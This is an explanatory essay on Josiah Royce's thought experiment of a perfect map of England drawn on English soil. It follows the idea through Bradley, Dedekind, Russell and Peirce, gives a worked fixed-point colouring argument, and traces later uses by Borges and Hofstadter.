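# Royce's map of England and the regress of models that contain themselves

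## What is Royce's map of England, and what did he use it to argue?

Royce's map of England is a thought experiment about a perfect map that lies inside the country it maps. The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1855–1916) supposed that someone levels a piece of English ground and draws on it a map of England that is exact in every detail. The map is now part of the surface of England, so an exact map has to show it. The smaller map inside the map has to show itself in turn, and so on without end. This series of maps within maps is the map regress. Royce described it in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), a long essay that he appended to *The World and the Individual*, his Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen. Readers of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges know Royce mainly for this map, as Peters notes in *Resemblance made absolutely exact* (2008).

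Royce called the map a trivial illustration. He used it in a dispute about how reality can be both one thing and many things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004), Royce was the leading American proponent of absolute idealism. This is the view that everything real, even what seems disconnected or contradictory, is ultimately united in the thought of a single all-embracing consciousness, the Absolute. The English philosopher F. H. Bradley held a version of the same view, but he had argued in *Appearance and Reality* (1893) that human thought cannot understand how the many things of experience come together in the Absolute. His argument challenged the aim of Royce's lectures, which was to explain how individual people fit into the Absolute.

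Royce sets out Bradley's reasoning at length. Suppose a thing has two qualities, A and B, and a relation C holds them together. If C is something in addition to A and B, then a further tie, D, must connect C to them. But D then needs a tie to the things it joins, and so on without end. Bradley concluded that any thinking in terms of qualities and relations gives us appearance and not truth. His conclusion depends on a premise that goes back to Aristotle, that an actually infinite collection is a contradiction. Royce accepted the endless process and set out to refute the premise. For that he needed an endless series that anyone could see follows from a single clear purpose.

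### The map on English ground

A map is perfect, in Royce's sense, when it stands in one-to-one correspondence with the ground, so that each detail of the ground has exactly one mark on the map and each mark belongs to exactly one detail. The scale and projection do not matter. At this stage, it also does not matter whether space is continuous. If the ground consisted of indivisible parts, one could still conceive of a perfect map of it somewhere else, with one mark for each part.

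Royce's map must record every contour and marking, natural or artificial, on the surface of England, and the map is itself an artificial marking on that surface. It must therefore contain a representation of its own outline and contents, which must contain another, and so on without end. The ground under the map would have to be infinitely divisible. An ordinary map laid on an English field avoids this problem because it leaves most things out. Royce imagines an observer with perfect eyesight looking down on the map. Inside the mapped England the observer sees a smaller England, inside that a smaller one again, and so on, in a series that clusters about a limiting point. If he found a last map with no map inside it, he would know that the map-maker had failed to record everything.

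Royce granted that nobody could make such a map. He claimed only that if someone did carry out the plan, there would be infinitely many maps, and that we can see why from the plan alone.

A critic might dismiss the map as a drawing that never gets finished, so Royce next supposes that some authority, such as a revelation, assures us that a perfect map of England already exists somewhere on English soil, however it was made. He puts the supposition this way: "A part of England perfectly maps all England, on a smaller scale." This sentence describes no process, but it implies that infinitely many maps exist together. Bradley would reject it as self-contradictory. Royce replies that people who believe the sentence and people who reject it have to agree about what it implies. That is enough for his immediate purpose, because both understand how one plan leads to infinitely many things. It does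 not show that the plan is possible, and Royce knew that he still had to defend the infinite itself.

### Dedekind's definition, and a table of doublings

For the defence, Royce turned to the German mathematician Richard Dedekind, who called a collection infinite if it can be put in one-to-one correspondence with a proper part of itself (a part that leaves something out), and finite otherwise. Mathematicians now call such infinite collections Dedekind-infinite. People usually define the infinite negatively, as what one cannot finish counting. Royce valued Dedekind's definition because it involves neither counting nor failing to reach an end, and because the perfect map already satisfies it, since the map is a proper part of England and matches the whole.

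Royce calls a whole of this sort a self-representative system, and he gives three conditions for it.

1. Every element has one and only one other element of the system as its image.
2. Different elements have different images.
3. At least one element is the image of nothing.

On the map, the third condition holds because a field in Cumberland has a mark on the map but is not itself a mark of anything. (The word "other" in the first condition fails at the limiting point, which depicts itself. Dedekind's definition does not contain the word, and the argument can do without it.)

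These conditions force the system to be infinite. Start from the field, which is not itself a mark on the map. Its mark is on the map, which is on English ground, so that mark has its own mark, which has another, and so on. The series can never return to an earlier member. If it did, we could trace both occurrences back step by step, since no mark stands for two things, and would eventually find that the field was a mark on the map. A single field outside the map therefore yields infinitely many distinct marks.

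Royce's cleaner example is the whole numbers, which he maps by doubling.

| Whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | … |
| Map of the map | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | … |
| Map of that | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | … |

Each number in the top row has one partner directly below it, and neither row has any numbers left over, although the second row lacks all the odd numbers. The third row doubles the second, just as the second doubles the first. Royce is interested in the third row because nobody has to construct it. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 are themselves whole numbers, so the doubling rule has already given them the partners 4, 8 and 12. If *f*(*n*) is the image of *n*, then *f* also determines *f*(*f*(*n*)). Squares, cubes or primes would work as well as doubles.

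Royce answers the objection that a whole must be greater than its part by arguing, following the mathematicians Bolzano and Cantor, that this axiom is true of finite collections and that people extended it to all collections without noticing. His answer has held up. Russell (1919) says much the same in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, in reply to Leibniz and others who thought it absurd that a part should equal the whole. He points out that "equal" has many meanings, and that there is no contradiction if it means only that the members of the part and the whole can be paired one to one.

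Russell retells the map in the same chapter. He calls Dedekind-infinite collections "reflexive", and Royce's map is one of his most striking examples. The map is part of England and corresponds to the whole of it, so part and whole must contain the same number of points. Russell is concerned with this result about number, whereas Royce cared about the maps within maps because he wanted a model of something that knows itself. Russell grants that Royce's point about the nesting is interesting but says that it need not occupy us. He then leaves "picturesque illustrations" for the number series, where he gives the same doublings as an abstract analogue of the map.

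### Two ways to avoid the regress

Royce did not think that everything that represents itself must be infinite. He mentions two exceptions, inexact maps and summary maps. On a summary map, one mark stands for many things, as the word "prime" can stand for all the prime numbers. All real maps are summary maps. A summary map of England "need contain no part" that exactly presents the map's own place and form, so the series can stop after one step, with England and one mark inside it.

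The other exception is exact, and a finite system of four elements, *abcd*, illustrates it. If *b* represents *a*, *c* represents *b*, *d* represents *c*, and *a* represents *d*, the image is *bcda*. Every element has its own representative, but no regress begins because the system represents itself by the whole of itself rather than by a part. Crystallographers use correspondences like this when they study the rotations that bring a crystal back into its own shape.

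The regress arises when a representation is both exact and a proper part of the thing it represents. If we drop either condition, a finite thing can represent itself. Royce sets these exceptions aside for reasons that concern his subject, not mathematics. He regards a summary map as a self-representation that has partly failed. He finds rearrangement unhelpful because we simply come across it, as we come across crystals, and because it gives no picture of a thought standing apart from its object. This is a reasonable choice of topic, but it becomes a problem if he later needs to show that the universe cannot represent itself in one of these other ways.

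### Is anything infinite in this sense?

Defining an infinite system does not show that one exists. The whole numbers would serve as an example if we could take them as given, but Dedekind wanted to derive them from something prior, so he offered a proof that infinite systems exist, which Royce quotes in full. Let *S* be my realm of thoughts, meaning all things that can be objects of my thought. For any *s* in *S*, let *s′* be the thought that *s* can be an object of my thought. I can think about *s′* too, so it also belongs to *S*. Different things give different thoughts of this form, and *S* also contains things that are not such thoughts, for example my own ego. So *S* corresponds one-to-one with a proper part of itself and is therefore infinite.

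Royce thought this profound and gave his own version. If I think that today is Tuesday, I can then think that this is one of my thoughts, then that this reflection is also one of my thoughts, and so on. The whole series comes from the single purpose of reflecting.

Russell rejected the proof in his chapter on the axiom of infinity, the assumption that the world contains infinitely many things. As he paraphrases the argument, every object has an idea, the idea is distinct from the object, and only some objects are ideas. He says the main error is to assume that there is an idea of every object. The series runs from Socrates to the idea of Socrates, then to the idea of that idea, and so on, but these ideas do not all exist in people's minds: "Beyond the third or fourth stage they become mythical." They might instead be Platonic ideas "laid up in heaven", but he doubts that there are any. Russell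 adds that it is unclear what an idea is supposed to be. If it is the object itself, the two are not distinct, and the proof needs them to be. If it is a description, each object has many, since Socrates is both the master of Plato and the husband of Xantippe, and the correspondence is no longer one-to-one. If it is something psychological, different people have many different ideas of Socrates, none of which is *the* idea of him.

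The point about descriptions does not seem to affect Dedekind's own wording, because his *s′* is one particular thought about *s*, not just any way of picking *s* out. He also speaks of what *can* be an object of thought, so the shortage of actual thoughts in actual heads does not immediately refute him. But if he relies on possible thoughts, my realm of thoughts is no longer something I find in myself, and we need a theory to establish that all these possible thoughts exist. A worse difficulty is that the totality of everything I can think of looks uncomfortably like the supposed class of all imaginable objects. Russell recalls in the same chapter that he applied Cantor's reasoning to that class in 1901 and arrived at a contradiction.

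Russell holds that the infinite is not self-contradictory, but that logic cannot prove it exists. He thinks observation cannot prove it either, since motion in tiny jerks would look just like continuous motion. This gives Royce half of what he wanted, because Bradley could no longer dismiss a thing as mere appearance simply because it is infinite. But Royce could not assume that a human mind, or the soil of England, contains an actual infinity.

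### From the Self to the universe

Royce partly anticipated this. He says that the Self is a self-representative system "in its complete expression", but that our moment-to-moment psychological life is not. Nobody actually runs through the Tuesday series. He means an ideal self that is fully aware of each of its thoughts as its own, and he argues, following Dedekind, that the number series is the bare skeleton of such a self. He picks one element of a self-representative system, calls it One, and represents the whole system by everything except One. The image of One, called Two, is the element that drops out when the representation is itself represented. The image of Two is Three, and so on. The order of the numbers thus comes from a single act of self-representation, without any counting.

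Royce next moves from the Self to everything there is. He begins with realism, the view that facts exist independently of anyone's knowing them. If *F* is a fact and someone supposes that *F* exists, the supposition is a fact too. So is the relation between the two, and so is the relation of that relation to everything else. This is Bradley's regress again, and Royce accepts it and agrees that it ruins realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* explains that a regress can count against a theory in two ways: it may reveal some other fault, or the endlessness may itself be the fault. Royce's objection to realism is of the first kind. He finds no harm in the endlessness itself, but in a world where everything is independent of everything else, each new link is one more independent thing, so nothing ever gets linked.

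Royce then uses the argument against Bradley, who held that to be real is to belong to experience. Suppose the Absolute has some character, such as being above all relations. It is a fact that the Absolute has this character, so the Absolute must experience that fact. It is a further fact that the Absolute experiences it, so the Absolute must experience that too, and so on without end. Bradley's Absolute therefore has the endless structure of a self, although Bradley had classed the self as mere appearance. Royce generalises this to the universe, which he says "contains a complete and perfect image, or view of itself", and he takes the map of England to show in miniature how all things are structured.

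Royce argues that an endless series can be complete by distinguishing having a last member from having all the members present. An endless series can never be complete in the first sense, and not even God could count to its end. But the rule of the series determines all its members and their order at once. If a single experience contained everything the rule determines, nothing would be missing, even though there would be no last member. Royce sees no contradiction in this, and there does not appear to be one. His argument removes an objection to the Absolute he describes, but leaves open whether the Absolute exists.

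The weak point is the claim that an experience which is aware of itself must contain a copy of itself as a proper part. If *E*(*x*) is the fact that the Absolute experiences *x*, Royce gets his infinite system provided that *E*(*x*) is always a further fact besides *x*, that different facts have different *E*'s, and that at least one fact is not of the form *E*(*x*). Bradley's definition of reality does not supply the first condition. If to be real just is to be felt, then a fact and the experiencing of it may be the same thing. In that case each fact corresponds to itself and the whole corresponds to the whole, which is a limiting case of the rearrangements that Royce had exempted from the regress. Or a single awareness might take in everything together, itself included. This would be a summary, and summaries need not go on for ever. Royce would object that a summary falls short of complete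 self-knowledge, and perhaps it does. But he set out to show that any Absolute must have the structure of the map, and for that he has to assume the point at issue, that awareness works as the map does, with a separate mark for each separate thing.

Bradley made a similar point when he answered Royce in 1910, though he said he was ignorant of mathematics. He says the series of reflections starts from a felt self, not from pure thought. That self already contains both itself and its object, in a unity that thought cannot explain, and the series never ends because no object of thought can ever be adequate to the self. In another reply, he says Royce assumes that the Absolute's rising above relations must itself be either another relation or nothing, and he rejects that assumption.

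He also attacks the map directly. He argues that a copy must exist apart from the original, yet Royce seems to want the copy to come into existence without altering the thing copied. This is a good objection to the story about drawing the map, since whoever draws on English ground changes England. It is much weaker against Royce's second version, in which the map simply exists as part of England. In that version there is no earlier, mapless England that the map could fail to match, and a part is different enough from the whole to correspond to it.

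Royce later gave up the picture of knowledge as copying. Under the influence of the American logician C. S. Peirce, who had criticised his use of logic, he came to treat representation as interpretation, in which an idea selects and emphasises some aspects of its object. Such an idea is much more like a summary map than the perfect map. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by *The Problem of Christianity* (1913) Royce had replaced the all-containing Absolute with an infinite community of interpreters and no longer held that the Absolute is complete at any actual time.

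## Could a perfect map of a country exist inside that country?

A perfect map can exist inside the country it maps if the ground is infinitely divisible, but not if the ground consists of finitely many parts. Royce did not prove that his plan is consistent even on infinitely divisible ground, but the proof is short.

### Colouring the ground

Let colours stand for everything the map has to record, and write *c*(*x*) for the colour of the place *x*. Let *f* be the rule that sends each place to its spot on the map, with different places going to different spots. The map is perfect if each spot has the colour of the place it depicts:

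*c*(*f*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) for every place *x* in the country.

A map inside the country is part of the country, so some of the places it depicts are spots on the map itself. If each spot must match the colour of the place it depicts, these requirements might conflict, or they might lead from spot to spot without ever determining a colour.

For example, suppose a country is a strip 600 km long, and a 1:1000 map lies along it, starting 200 km from one end. Then *f*(*x*) = 200 + *x*/1000, with *x* in kilometres from that end, and the map runs from 200 to 200.6 km. The ground outside the map can have any colours. The spot at 200.3 km depicts the place at 300 km, which is outside the map, so it takes that place's colour. The spot at 200.2003 km depicts the spot at 200.3 km, so it takes the same colour.

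Only the fixed point, which lies exactly on the place it depicts, never leads outside the map. Solving *p* = 200 + *p*/1000 puts it at *p* = 200,000/999, or about 200.2002 km. Every other spot leads outside after finitely many steps, because each step from a spot to the place it depicts multiplies the distance from *p* by 1000. A spot one micrometre from *p* depicts a spot one millimetre away, which depicts a spot one metre away, which depicts a place one kilometre away, well off the map.

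The colours outside the map therefore settle the colour of every spot on it except *p*. No spot receives two colours, since each depicts only one place. At *p* the requirement says only that *c*(*p*) = *c*(*p*), so any colour will do. A perfect map thus exists for every way of colouring the rest of the country, and the same argument works for a map on a surface. The maps within it close in on *p*:

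| Map | From (km) | To (km) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 | 200.6 | 600 m |
| 2nd | 200.2 | 200.2006 | 0.6 m |
| 3rd | 200.2002 | 200.2002006 | 0.6 mm |
| 4th | 200.2002002 | 200.2002002006 | 0.6 micrometres |
| 5th | 200.2002002002 | 200.2002002002006 | 0.6 nanometres |

Each of these maps contains every colour in the country, so every colour appears within any distance of *p*, however small. Unless the whole country is one colour, no colour at *p* can continue the surrounding pattern smoothly.

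The free choice of colour at *p* also depends on the map using the same colours as the ground. Suppose the country is black and white and the map is a photographic negative. We can still trace every other spot back to the ground outside the map, reversing the colour at each step. But *p* represents itself, so it would have to be the opposite of its own colour. A perfect negative of the country therefore cannot exist inside it.

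### Peirce and the point that depicts itself

Royce mentions the limiting point of the maps only to say that one could determine its position exactly. C. S. Peirce thought this point was the most interesting thing about the maps. In a 1903 lecture, in a passage headed *Degenerate Thirdness*, he imagines a map lying on the soil of the country it depicts. The map may distort the provinces to any extent, but it must keep neighbouring parts next to each other, match its points one to one with those of the country, and show every speck on every grain of sand. It must therefore contain a map of itself, which contains another map, and so on without end. One point lies in all the maps and is the map of itself.

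Peirce used the point common to all the maps to illustrate his theory of signs, in which a sign represents an object to a further sign that interprets it. Each map represents the country to the next map, in which it appears as a map of the country. The common point represents only itself, and only to itself. Peirce calls it "the precise analogue of pure self-consciousness", by which he means a mere feeling with a dim sense of being the beginning of a thought. He grants that this sounds nonsensical, and tells of a minister who prayed to an "All-Sufficient, Self-Sufficient, Insufficient God". The point is self-sufficient, but it is not insufficient, that is, no representation at all, because it is only one point on a continuous map.

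For Royce, the image of a self is the whole series of maps, with each reflection followed by another. Peirce instead places self-consciousness at the one point, *p*, where there is nothing further to reflect on. In the colouring, *p* may have any colour, so nobody could learn anything about the country by looking at it. Such a point may be an adequate image of a mere feeling, but it leaves out everything a person knows about himself.

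The two images also need different kinds of ground. Royce correctly notes in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* that his ground need not be a continuum. Suppose the strip contains only the places whose distance in kilometres is a finite decimal, such as 300 or 200.2003. Dividing a finite decimal by 1000 and adding 200 gives another finite decimal, so the strip still contains the perfect map and all the maps inside it. But *p* is 200.2002002…, which never ends, so the strip does not contain Peirce's point, the place that depicts itself.

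Peirce told his audience that they might have heard something like this from Royce, and that they would notice "an important divergency". He said that the idea belonged to neither of them, and that he had used it in this connection thirty years earlier, but he did not say whose it was. Colapietro (2019), in *C. S. Peirce and Josiah Royce*, quotes a letter to William James about the book to which Royce attached his map. In it, Peirce called the book's ideas "very beautiful" and its logic "most execrable".

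Peirce later became more cautious about signs that represent themselves. In notebook entries from 1909, published as *Division of signs* (2015), he writes that if a sign represents itself, it does so as part of another sign that represents something else. The point on the map still fits this description. But a few days later he concludes that "no act of thinking can involve thinking about that very act of thinking". If he was right, the point on the map has no counterpart in any actual act of thought, and the pure self-consciousness he described in 1903 is at most a limiting case.

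### How many points depict themselves?

On continuous ground, a map that shrinks all distances in a fixed ratio has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point that depicts itself. The nested maps shrink toward this point. There cannot be a second fixed point, because the distance between the two would be the same on the map as on the ground, but the map shrinks every distance.

This argument fails if the map can be distorted by any amount, as Peirce allows. There is still at least one fixed point, because the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved a few years after the lecture that any continuous mapping of a disc into itself leaves some point where it was. The same holds for any country that could be stretched into a disc. But the maps may have far more than one point in common. For example, a map of a round country with a radius of 200 km could show the inner disc, out to 100 km, at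 full size but turned through a quarter circle about the centre, with the outer ring turned in the same way and squeezed to half its width. This map has a radius of 150 km, the map inside it 125 km, and the next 112.5 km, and all the maps in the series contain the whole inner disc.

Within that disc only the centre depicts itself. The other places fall into cycles of four, in which each place depicts the one before it and the first depicts the last. Royce had set aside this rearrangement, *abcd*, but it occurs here inside a map of the kind he wanted. The colours outside the disc do not determine the colours within it, because no trail from the disc leaves it. In 1909 Peirce considers a similar cycle, a ring with a repeating pattern that is a picture of itself if one starts from a different point.

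Peirce also requires the country to have a single boundary line, and the theorem fails without some such condition. An atoll, a ring of land around a lagoon, has two boundaries. A map that turns the ring through a quarter circle and squeezes it towards the lagoon moves every point, so no point depicts itself. In another passage in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), he says that a map laid on the soil of an island must have a point that depicts itself "under all ordinary circumstances", which presumably excludes the atoll with this map.

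### A country made of finitely many parts

A perfect map needs a separate part for each part of the country. If the country has finitely many parts and the map occupies only some of them, the map has too few parts, just as ten fields cannot each have a separate plot among nine. A perfect map therefore cannot exist inside a finite country, whatever the map's shape or scale, and only a summary map would fit.

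The atoms in solid ground lie roughly a quarter of a nanometre apart. At 1:1000, the fifth map of the 600 km strip is 0.6 nanometres long, so it has room for only two or three atoms in a row, and a sixth map would be smaller than an atom. But even the first map is imperfect, because a row of atoms 600 m long has one atom for every thousand in a row 600 km long, so each has to stand for a thousand. On a two-dimensional map, each atom would have to stand for a million.

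The village of Bourton-on-the-Water in Gloucestershire has a real model that contains a model of itself. According to Historic England's *Model village to rear of The Old New Inn* (2013), eight local craftsmen worked on a 1:9 stone model of the village centre between 1936 and 1940. It stands behind an inn in the area modelled, so it includes the inn and, in the model inn's garden, a model of the model at 1:81. The Old New Inn's *The Model Village* lists two more levels, one at 1:729 and a last one at 1:6,561, which is only paint. Hooton's *The village inside a village inside a village inside a village* (2015) puts the width of the 1:729 model at about a foot, so the painted one can be little more than an inch across. The Paris Review's *The Model-Village Preservation Society* (2017) reports three models instead of four, but its writer was counting copies of a pub and presumably did not count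 the painted one.

The builders stopped there because of the limits of their tools and patience, long before they reached the scale of atoms. Stopping didn't spoil the model, because it had left out details from the start. Historic England notes that only two of the buildings have visible interiors, and that the model church is in the wrong place because the real one stands just outside the area covered. The Paris Review adds that an industrial park and housing built since the 1930s are missing. The owners update the shop signs when the real shops change theirs, and in a perfect model they would have to repeat each change on every level.

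### Drawing the map, and when a regress is vicious

The colouring argument applies to a map that already exists, but drawing one raises a further problem. Suppose a draughtsman adds a road of length *L* to the country outside the map. He has to draw a copy of length *L*/1000 on the first map, another of length *L*/1,000,000 on the second, and so on. The copies add up to *L*/999, so a road of 99.9 km needs only 100 m of extra line. Because this total is finite, he needs only a finite amount of ink and, if his pen moves at a steady speed, a finite amount of time. But he has to complete infinitely many steps in that time, which philosophers call a supertask. He never finishes if every stroke takes at least a millionth of a second.

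The map may exist even if supertasks are absurd. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, makes a similar point about the Grand Hotel, an imaginary full hotel with infinitely many rooms. It can take infinitely many new guests if everyone moves to the room with double their current number, which frees the odd-numbered rooms. Some philosophers find this so absurd that they conclude there cannot be infinitely many real things. Maurin replies that the troubling part is moving the guests, which is a supertask. Even if supertasks are absurd, it does not follow that infinitely many things cannot exist. Likewise, the colouring assigns a colour to each spot without anyone having to apply the paint.

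Maurin also gives a test for whether a regress is vicious, that is, a reason to reject the theory that leads to it. In a vicious regress the first item depends on the second, the second on the third, and so on without end, so the first is never fully supported. In a harmless regress each item depends on the one before it, and the endless series is only a side effect. She credits an early form of the idea to Russell, who in 1903 objected to an endless process only if it arises in analysing what a proposition means.

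On this test the map regress is harmless. A spot on the third map gets its colour from the second map, which gets it from the first, which gets it from the open country, where the colours do not depend on the map. But the equation *c*(*f*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) is not enough to show that the regress is harmless. Suppose a landowner insists on painting every place to match its spot on the map. To paint the place at 300 km, he looks at the spot at 200.3 km, which he has to paint to match the spot at 200.2003 km, and so on inwards, so he never finds a colour to start from. A finished country would satisfy the same equation, but the regress is vicious because the colours now depend on one another in the opposite direction.

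Another objection is that an England made of finitely many atoms has no room for infinitely many maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about time. An endless series of past events, each caused by an earlier one, has the same structure as the series of natural numbers, which worries few people. But there is evidence that past time is finite and some reason to think that it has a smallest unit, so there may be no room for infinitely many such events. Maurin would say that the regress of maps is only a symptom, and she quotes the philosopher P. T. Geach's remark that often "the real trouble arises already at the first step". That is true here, because the first map already has too few parts to represent every part of England.

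Maurin's test also applies to Royce's dispute with Bradley. If the qualities A and B are already together, and we are only describing their tie, then the tie's own ties, and so on, the series is as harmless as the maps. But if each tie can connect things only because a further tie connects it, then A and B are never together, and the consistency of infinite collections does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction. Bradley's regress is arguably objectionable if we want an analysis of what it is for a thing to have a property, but arguably not if we only want to know what in the world makes it true that the thing has it. Bradley was asking how it is possible for many things to come together in one, which is closer to asking for an analysis, and he could still have asked this if Royce had pointed to an actual perfect map on English soil.

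## What did Borges and Hofstadter make of a map that contains itself?

Jorge Luis Borges used Royce's map to suggest that readers might themselves be fictional characters. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a self is a kind of loop that forms when a system becomes able to represent itself. There is no clear evidence that Hofstadter knew of Royce's map, but his examples have much the same structure. One of them, a program that prints its own code, shows how a finite thing can describe itself exactly.

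### Borges's version of Royce

Borges first wrote about the map in a 1939 essay, *When Fiction Lives in Fiction*, where he says he came across it around 1921 in one of Russell's books. Peters concludes that this must have been *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, in which Russell describes Royce's map. By 1944 Borges was quoting Royce's *The World and the Individual* in an essay on time, so he probably read at least some of Royce in between. Years later he put the map next to Zeno's paradox in *Another Poem of Gifts*, a list of things he is grateful for.

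Borges's best-known version is in *Partial Magic in the Quixote* (1949), an essay on Cervantes's novel. He presents it as a quotation, but it is a paraphrase of a long passage, condensed into a few sentences. Royce wanted the map to show "every contour and marking, natural or artificial". In *Jorge Luis Borges on fiction and reality*, an English excerpt from the essay, Borges writes instead that the map leaves out "no detail of the soil of England". Without the word "artificial", Borges's readers must work out for themselves that the map is one of the things to be mapped.

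Royce says that the map must contain "a representation of its own contour and contents", and that the ground must be infinitely divisible. Borges writes that the map "should contain a map of the map", and so on to infinity, but he leaves out both the condition about the ground and the dispute with Bradley. He introduces the map as one of philosophy's inventions, which he thinks "no less fantastic than those of art".

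### Are we characters too?

Borges asks why it disturbs us that the map contains the map, that Don Quixote reads the *Quixote* and that Hamlet watches *Hamlet*. He answers that if characters can be readers or spectators, then we, their readers and spectators, "can be fictitious". He also cites Thomas Carlyle's remark that history is an infinite sacred book that all people write and read, and in which they are also written.

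This argument is weak. It is true only in the novel that Don Quixote reads, whereas anyone who actually reads must exist. Borges could reply that Don Quixote might reason in the same way and be wrong, but it would also be true only in the novel that he reasoned. We cannot tell from a description of a reader, however detailed, whether the reader exists. But that is true of descriptions of anyone, so readers have no more reason than bakers to suspect that they are fictitious.

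Borges says only that these inversions "suggest" his conclusion, which he offers to explain a feeling. It may well explain the feeling we get from a character who reads his own story, but it fits the map less well, since the map has no reader in it. The nearest equivalent would be to wonder whether England is itself a mark on some larger map, which nothing in Royce's plan implies. His endless series of maps starts from English ground that depicts nothing.

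The literary examples are also much less exact than the map. In Don Quixote's library the priest and the barber find *Galatea*, an earlier book by Cervantes, rather than *Don Quixote* itself. The priest (Borges misremembers him as the barber) turns out to be a friend of Cervantes, though not much of an admirer. In the second part of the novel the characters discuss the first part, which does not include that discussion. The play that Hamlet watches resembles his father's murder, but no prince in it watches a play. In each case the inner work is at most a summary map of the outer one, so no endless series follows.

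### Scheherazade and night 602

Borges thought he had an example that did go on without end. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a king marries a new wife every night and has her beheaded at dawn, until Scheherazade keeps herself alive by telling him stories. According to Borges, on night 602 she tells the king his own story, which contains all the others and also itself. If she continues, the story will become circular and he will listen to it forever.

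Each of Royce's maps is smaller than the one before, so they all fit into one field with the rest of England around them. But if Scheherazade repeats the earlier nights word for word, each retelling takes as long as the last and ends with the start of another, so she never reaches night 603. To finish, she would have to tell each version faster than the one before, by a fixed factor. "Circular" is a fair word for what the king would hear, because he could not tell from the words alone whether the story had gone one level deeper or back to the beginning.

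Scholars have doubted that the night exists. *La Six Cent Deuxième Nuit* (Ararou, 2002) reports that one earlier scholar could not find it but did not rule it out, since the *Nights* had grown and changed for centuries. Two others decided that Borges had made it up. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Borges repeatedly attributed a story of his own to the *Nights*, as *Traces of the Thousand and One Nights in Borges* (Fishburn, 2004) points out.

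Ararou eventually found a candidate by accident. It was night 363 of a Spanish translation, where a note called it a variant of the story in the book's introduction. He then found the same tale as night 602 in both Richard Burton's English translation, which Borges had read since childhood, and an edition from Cairo.

In this tale a prince sees a demon coming and climbs a tree. The demon opens a chest, lets out a young woman and falls asleep with his head in her lap. She notices the prince and threatens to wake the demon unless he comes down and sleeps with her. Afterwards she takes his ring, adds it to the many she already has, and sends him home. The king and his brother have almost the same adventure in the introduction, before Scheherazade appears. Ararou takes the prince's tale to be Borges's night, and suggests that the story would have become circular if the prince had decided to take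 revenge on women, as the king did.

Ararou has made a good case that Borges did not invent the number 602. But the tale in these editions repeats only one episode of the introduction. Scheherazade does not appear in it and nobody tells any stories, so it cannot lead back to itself. Borges came closer to describing this tale in the 1939 essay, where he says that one of her stories is "almost" the story of the whole book. In his story *The Garden of Forking Paths* he moves the night to the centre of the book and has her retell everything "verbatim", though Fishburn notes that night 602 is not the centre of 1001 nights.

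### The map as large as the empire

Some of Borges's readers confuse Royce's map with the one in *Of Exactitude in Science*, a one-paragraph story by Borges and Bioy Casares usually known in English as *On Exactitude in Science*. The story describes an empire whose cartographers made a full-scale map that "coincided with it point for point". Later generations found the map cumbersome and left it to the sun and rain. Animals and beggars now shelter under the scraps that survive in the western deserts. Lewis Carroll had made a similar joke in *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), where a German professor describes a map with a scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so the country now serves as its own map and does "nearly as well".

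Carroll's country that serves as its own map is one of the exceptions Royce allowed. The whole country, rather than a part of it, represents the country, so no regress begins. A paper map spread over the whole empire is slightly different because it can record what lies underneath. If it had to record the surface as it now is, including the paper, each point would only have to match itself, so any sheet would qualify, even a blank one.

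Peters thinks that the full-scale map and the nested map are "ultimately convertible", because we can follow Royce's series outwards as well as inwards. He imagines a map of England at twice full size, laid over the country and extending into the sea. The map must keep showing whatever covers the ground, which is now the map itself, so it must show itself enlarged, then enlarged again. If each doubling took a second, the map would soon show only a magnified point.

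The colouring rule from Royce's map explains why. On the double-size map, a spot 100 km from the centre depicts the place 50 km from the centre. The map covers that place too, so its colour depends on the place at 25 km, and so on. On Royce's map, this sequence leads to ground outside the map, where the colours do not depend on it. On Peters's map it never does, so the regress is vicious, unlike Royce's. The two kinds of map are therefore less interchangeable than Peters suggests.

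### Why Borges did not become a Roycean

Peters's main claim is that Royce believed the map shows how the universe is made, while Borges enjoyed grand pictures of the universe but looked for the place where they fail. Peters thinks this brings Borges closer to William James, Royce's friend and opponent. In a 1945 preface to James's lectures on pragmatism, Borges wrote that a universe of many independent things might be less beautiful than a single unified one, but was perhaps the only kind in which people have something to do.

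Peters also finds in Borges the idea that a perfect copy still differs from its original. In *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*, a modern author writes passages that match Cervantes word for word but mean something different, because a different man wrote them at a different time. The point is good for books, but it does not refute Royce, who needed only a one-to-one correspondence. Royce warned in his lectures that an idea could be false if it looked too much like its object.

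The contrast between Royce and Borges is clearer in how they used Cantor's mathematics of the infinite. Royce used it to defend an endless series of exact copies, while Borges used it in 1936 to argue against Nietzsche's doctrine that everything will happen again in exactly the same way. Between any two fractions there are infinitely many others, so Borges concluded that the probability of an exact repetition is zero. But infinitely many possibilities do not rule out repetition. Royce's map, for example, needs infinitely divisible ground, yet every detail of England recurs on it infinitely often.

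### A camera and a strange loop

Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* asks how a self can come out of matter "as selfless as a stone or a puddle" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Why being stranded is so inspiring*). He returned to the question in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Reviewers trace his ideas to the mathematician Kurt Gödel, the artist M. C. Escher and the composer J. S. Bach, and do not mention Royce.

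The example closest to the map is video feedback, in which a camera films the screen showing its own picture. The reviewer in Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* tried it with a webcam and saw a long corridor of screens, each inside the last. When he twisted the camera, the corridor became a spiral, and a glint of sunlight caught in it slowly grew into what looked like a red and blue planet.

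The corridor is a map regress that takes time to draw, because each picture shows the screen as it was a moment earlier. At thirty pictures a second, the tenth screen inwards is a third of a second out of date. The copies also become too small to display. If each screen is half as wide as the one around it and the outermost is 1,000 dots wide, the tenth inner screen is about one dot wide. If the camera zooms in until the copies no longer shrink, a stray glint can persist from one picture to the next, and the pattern no longer depends only on what is in the room.

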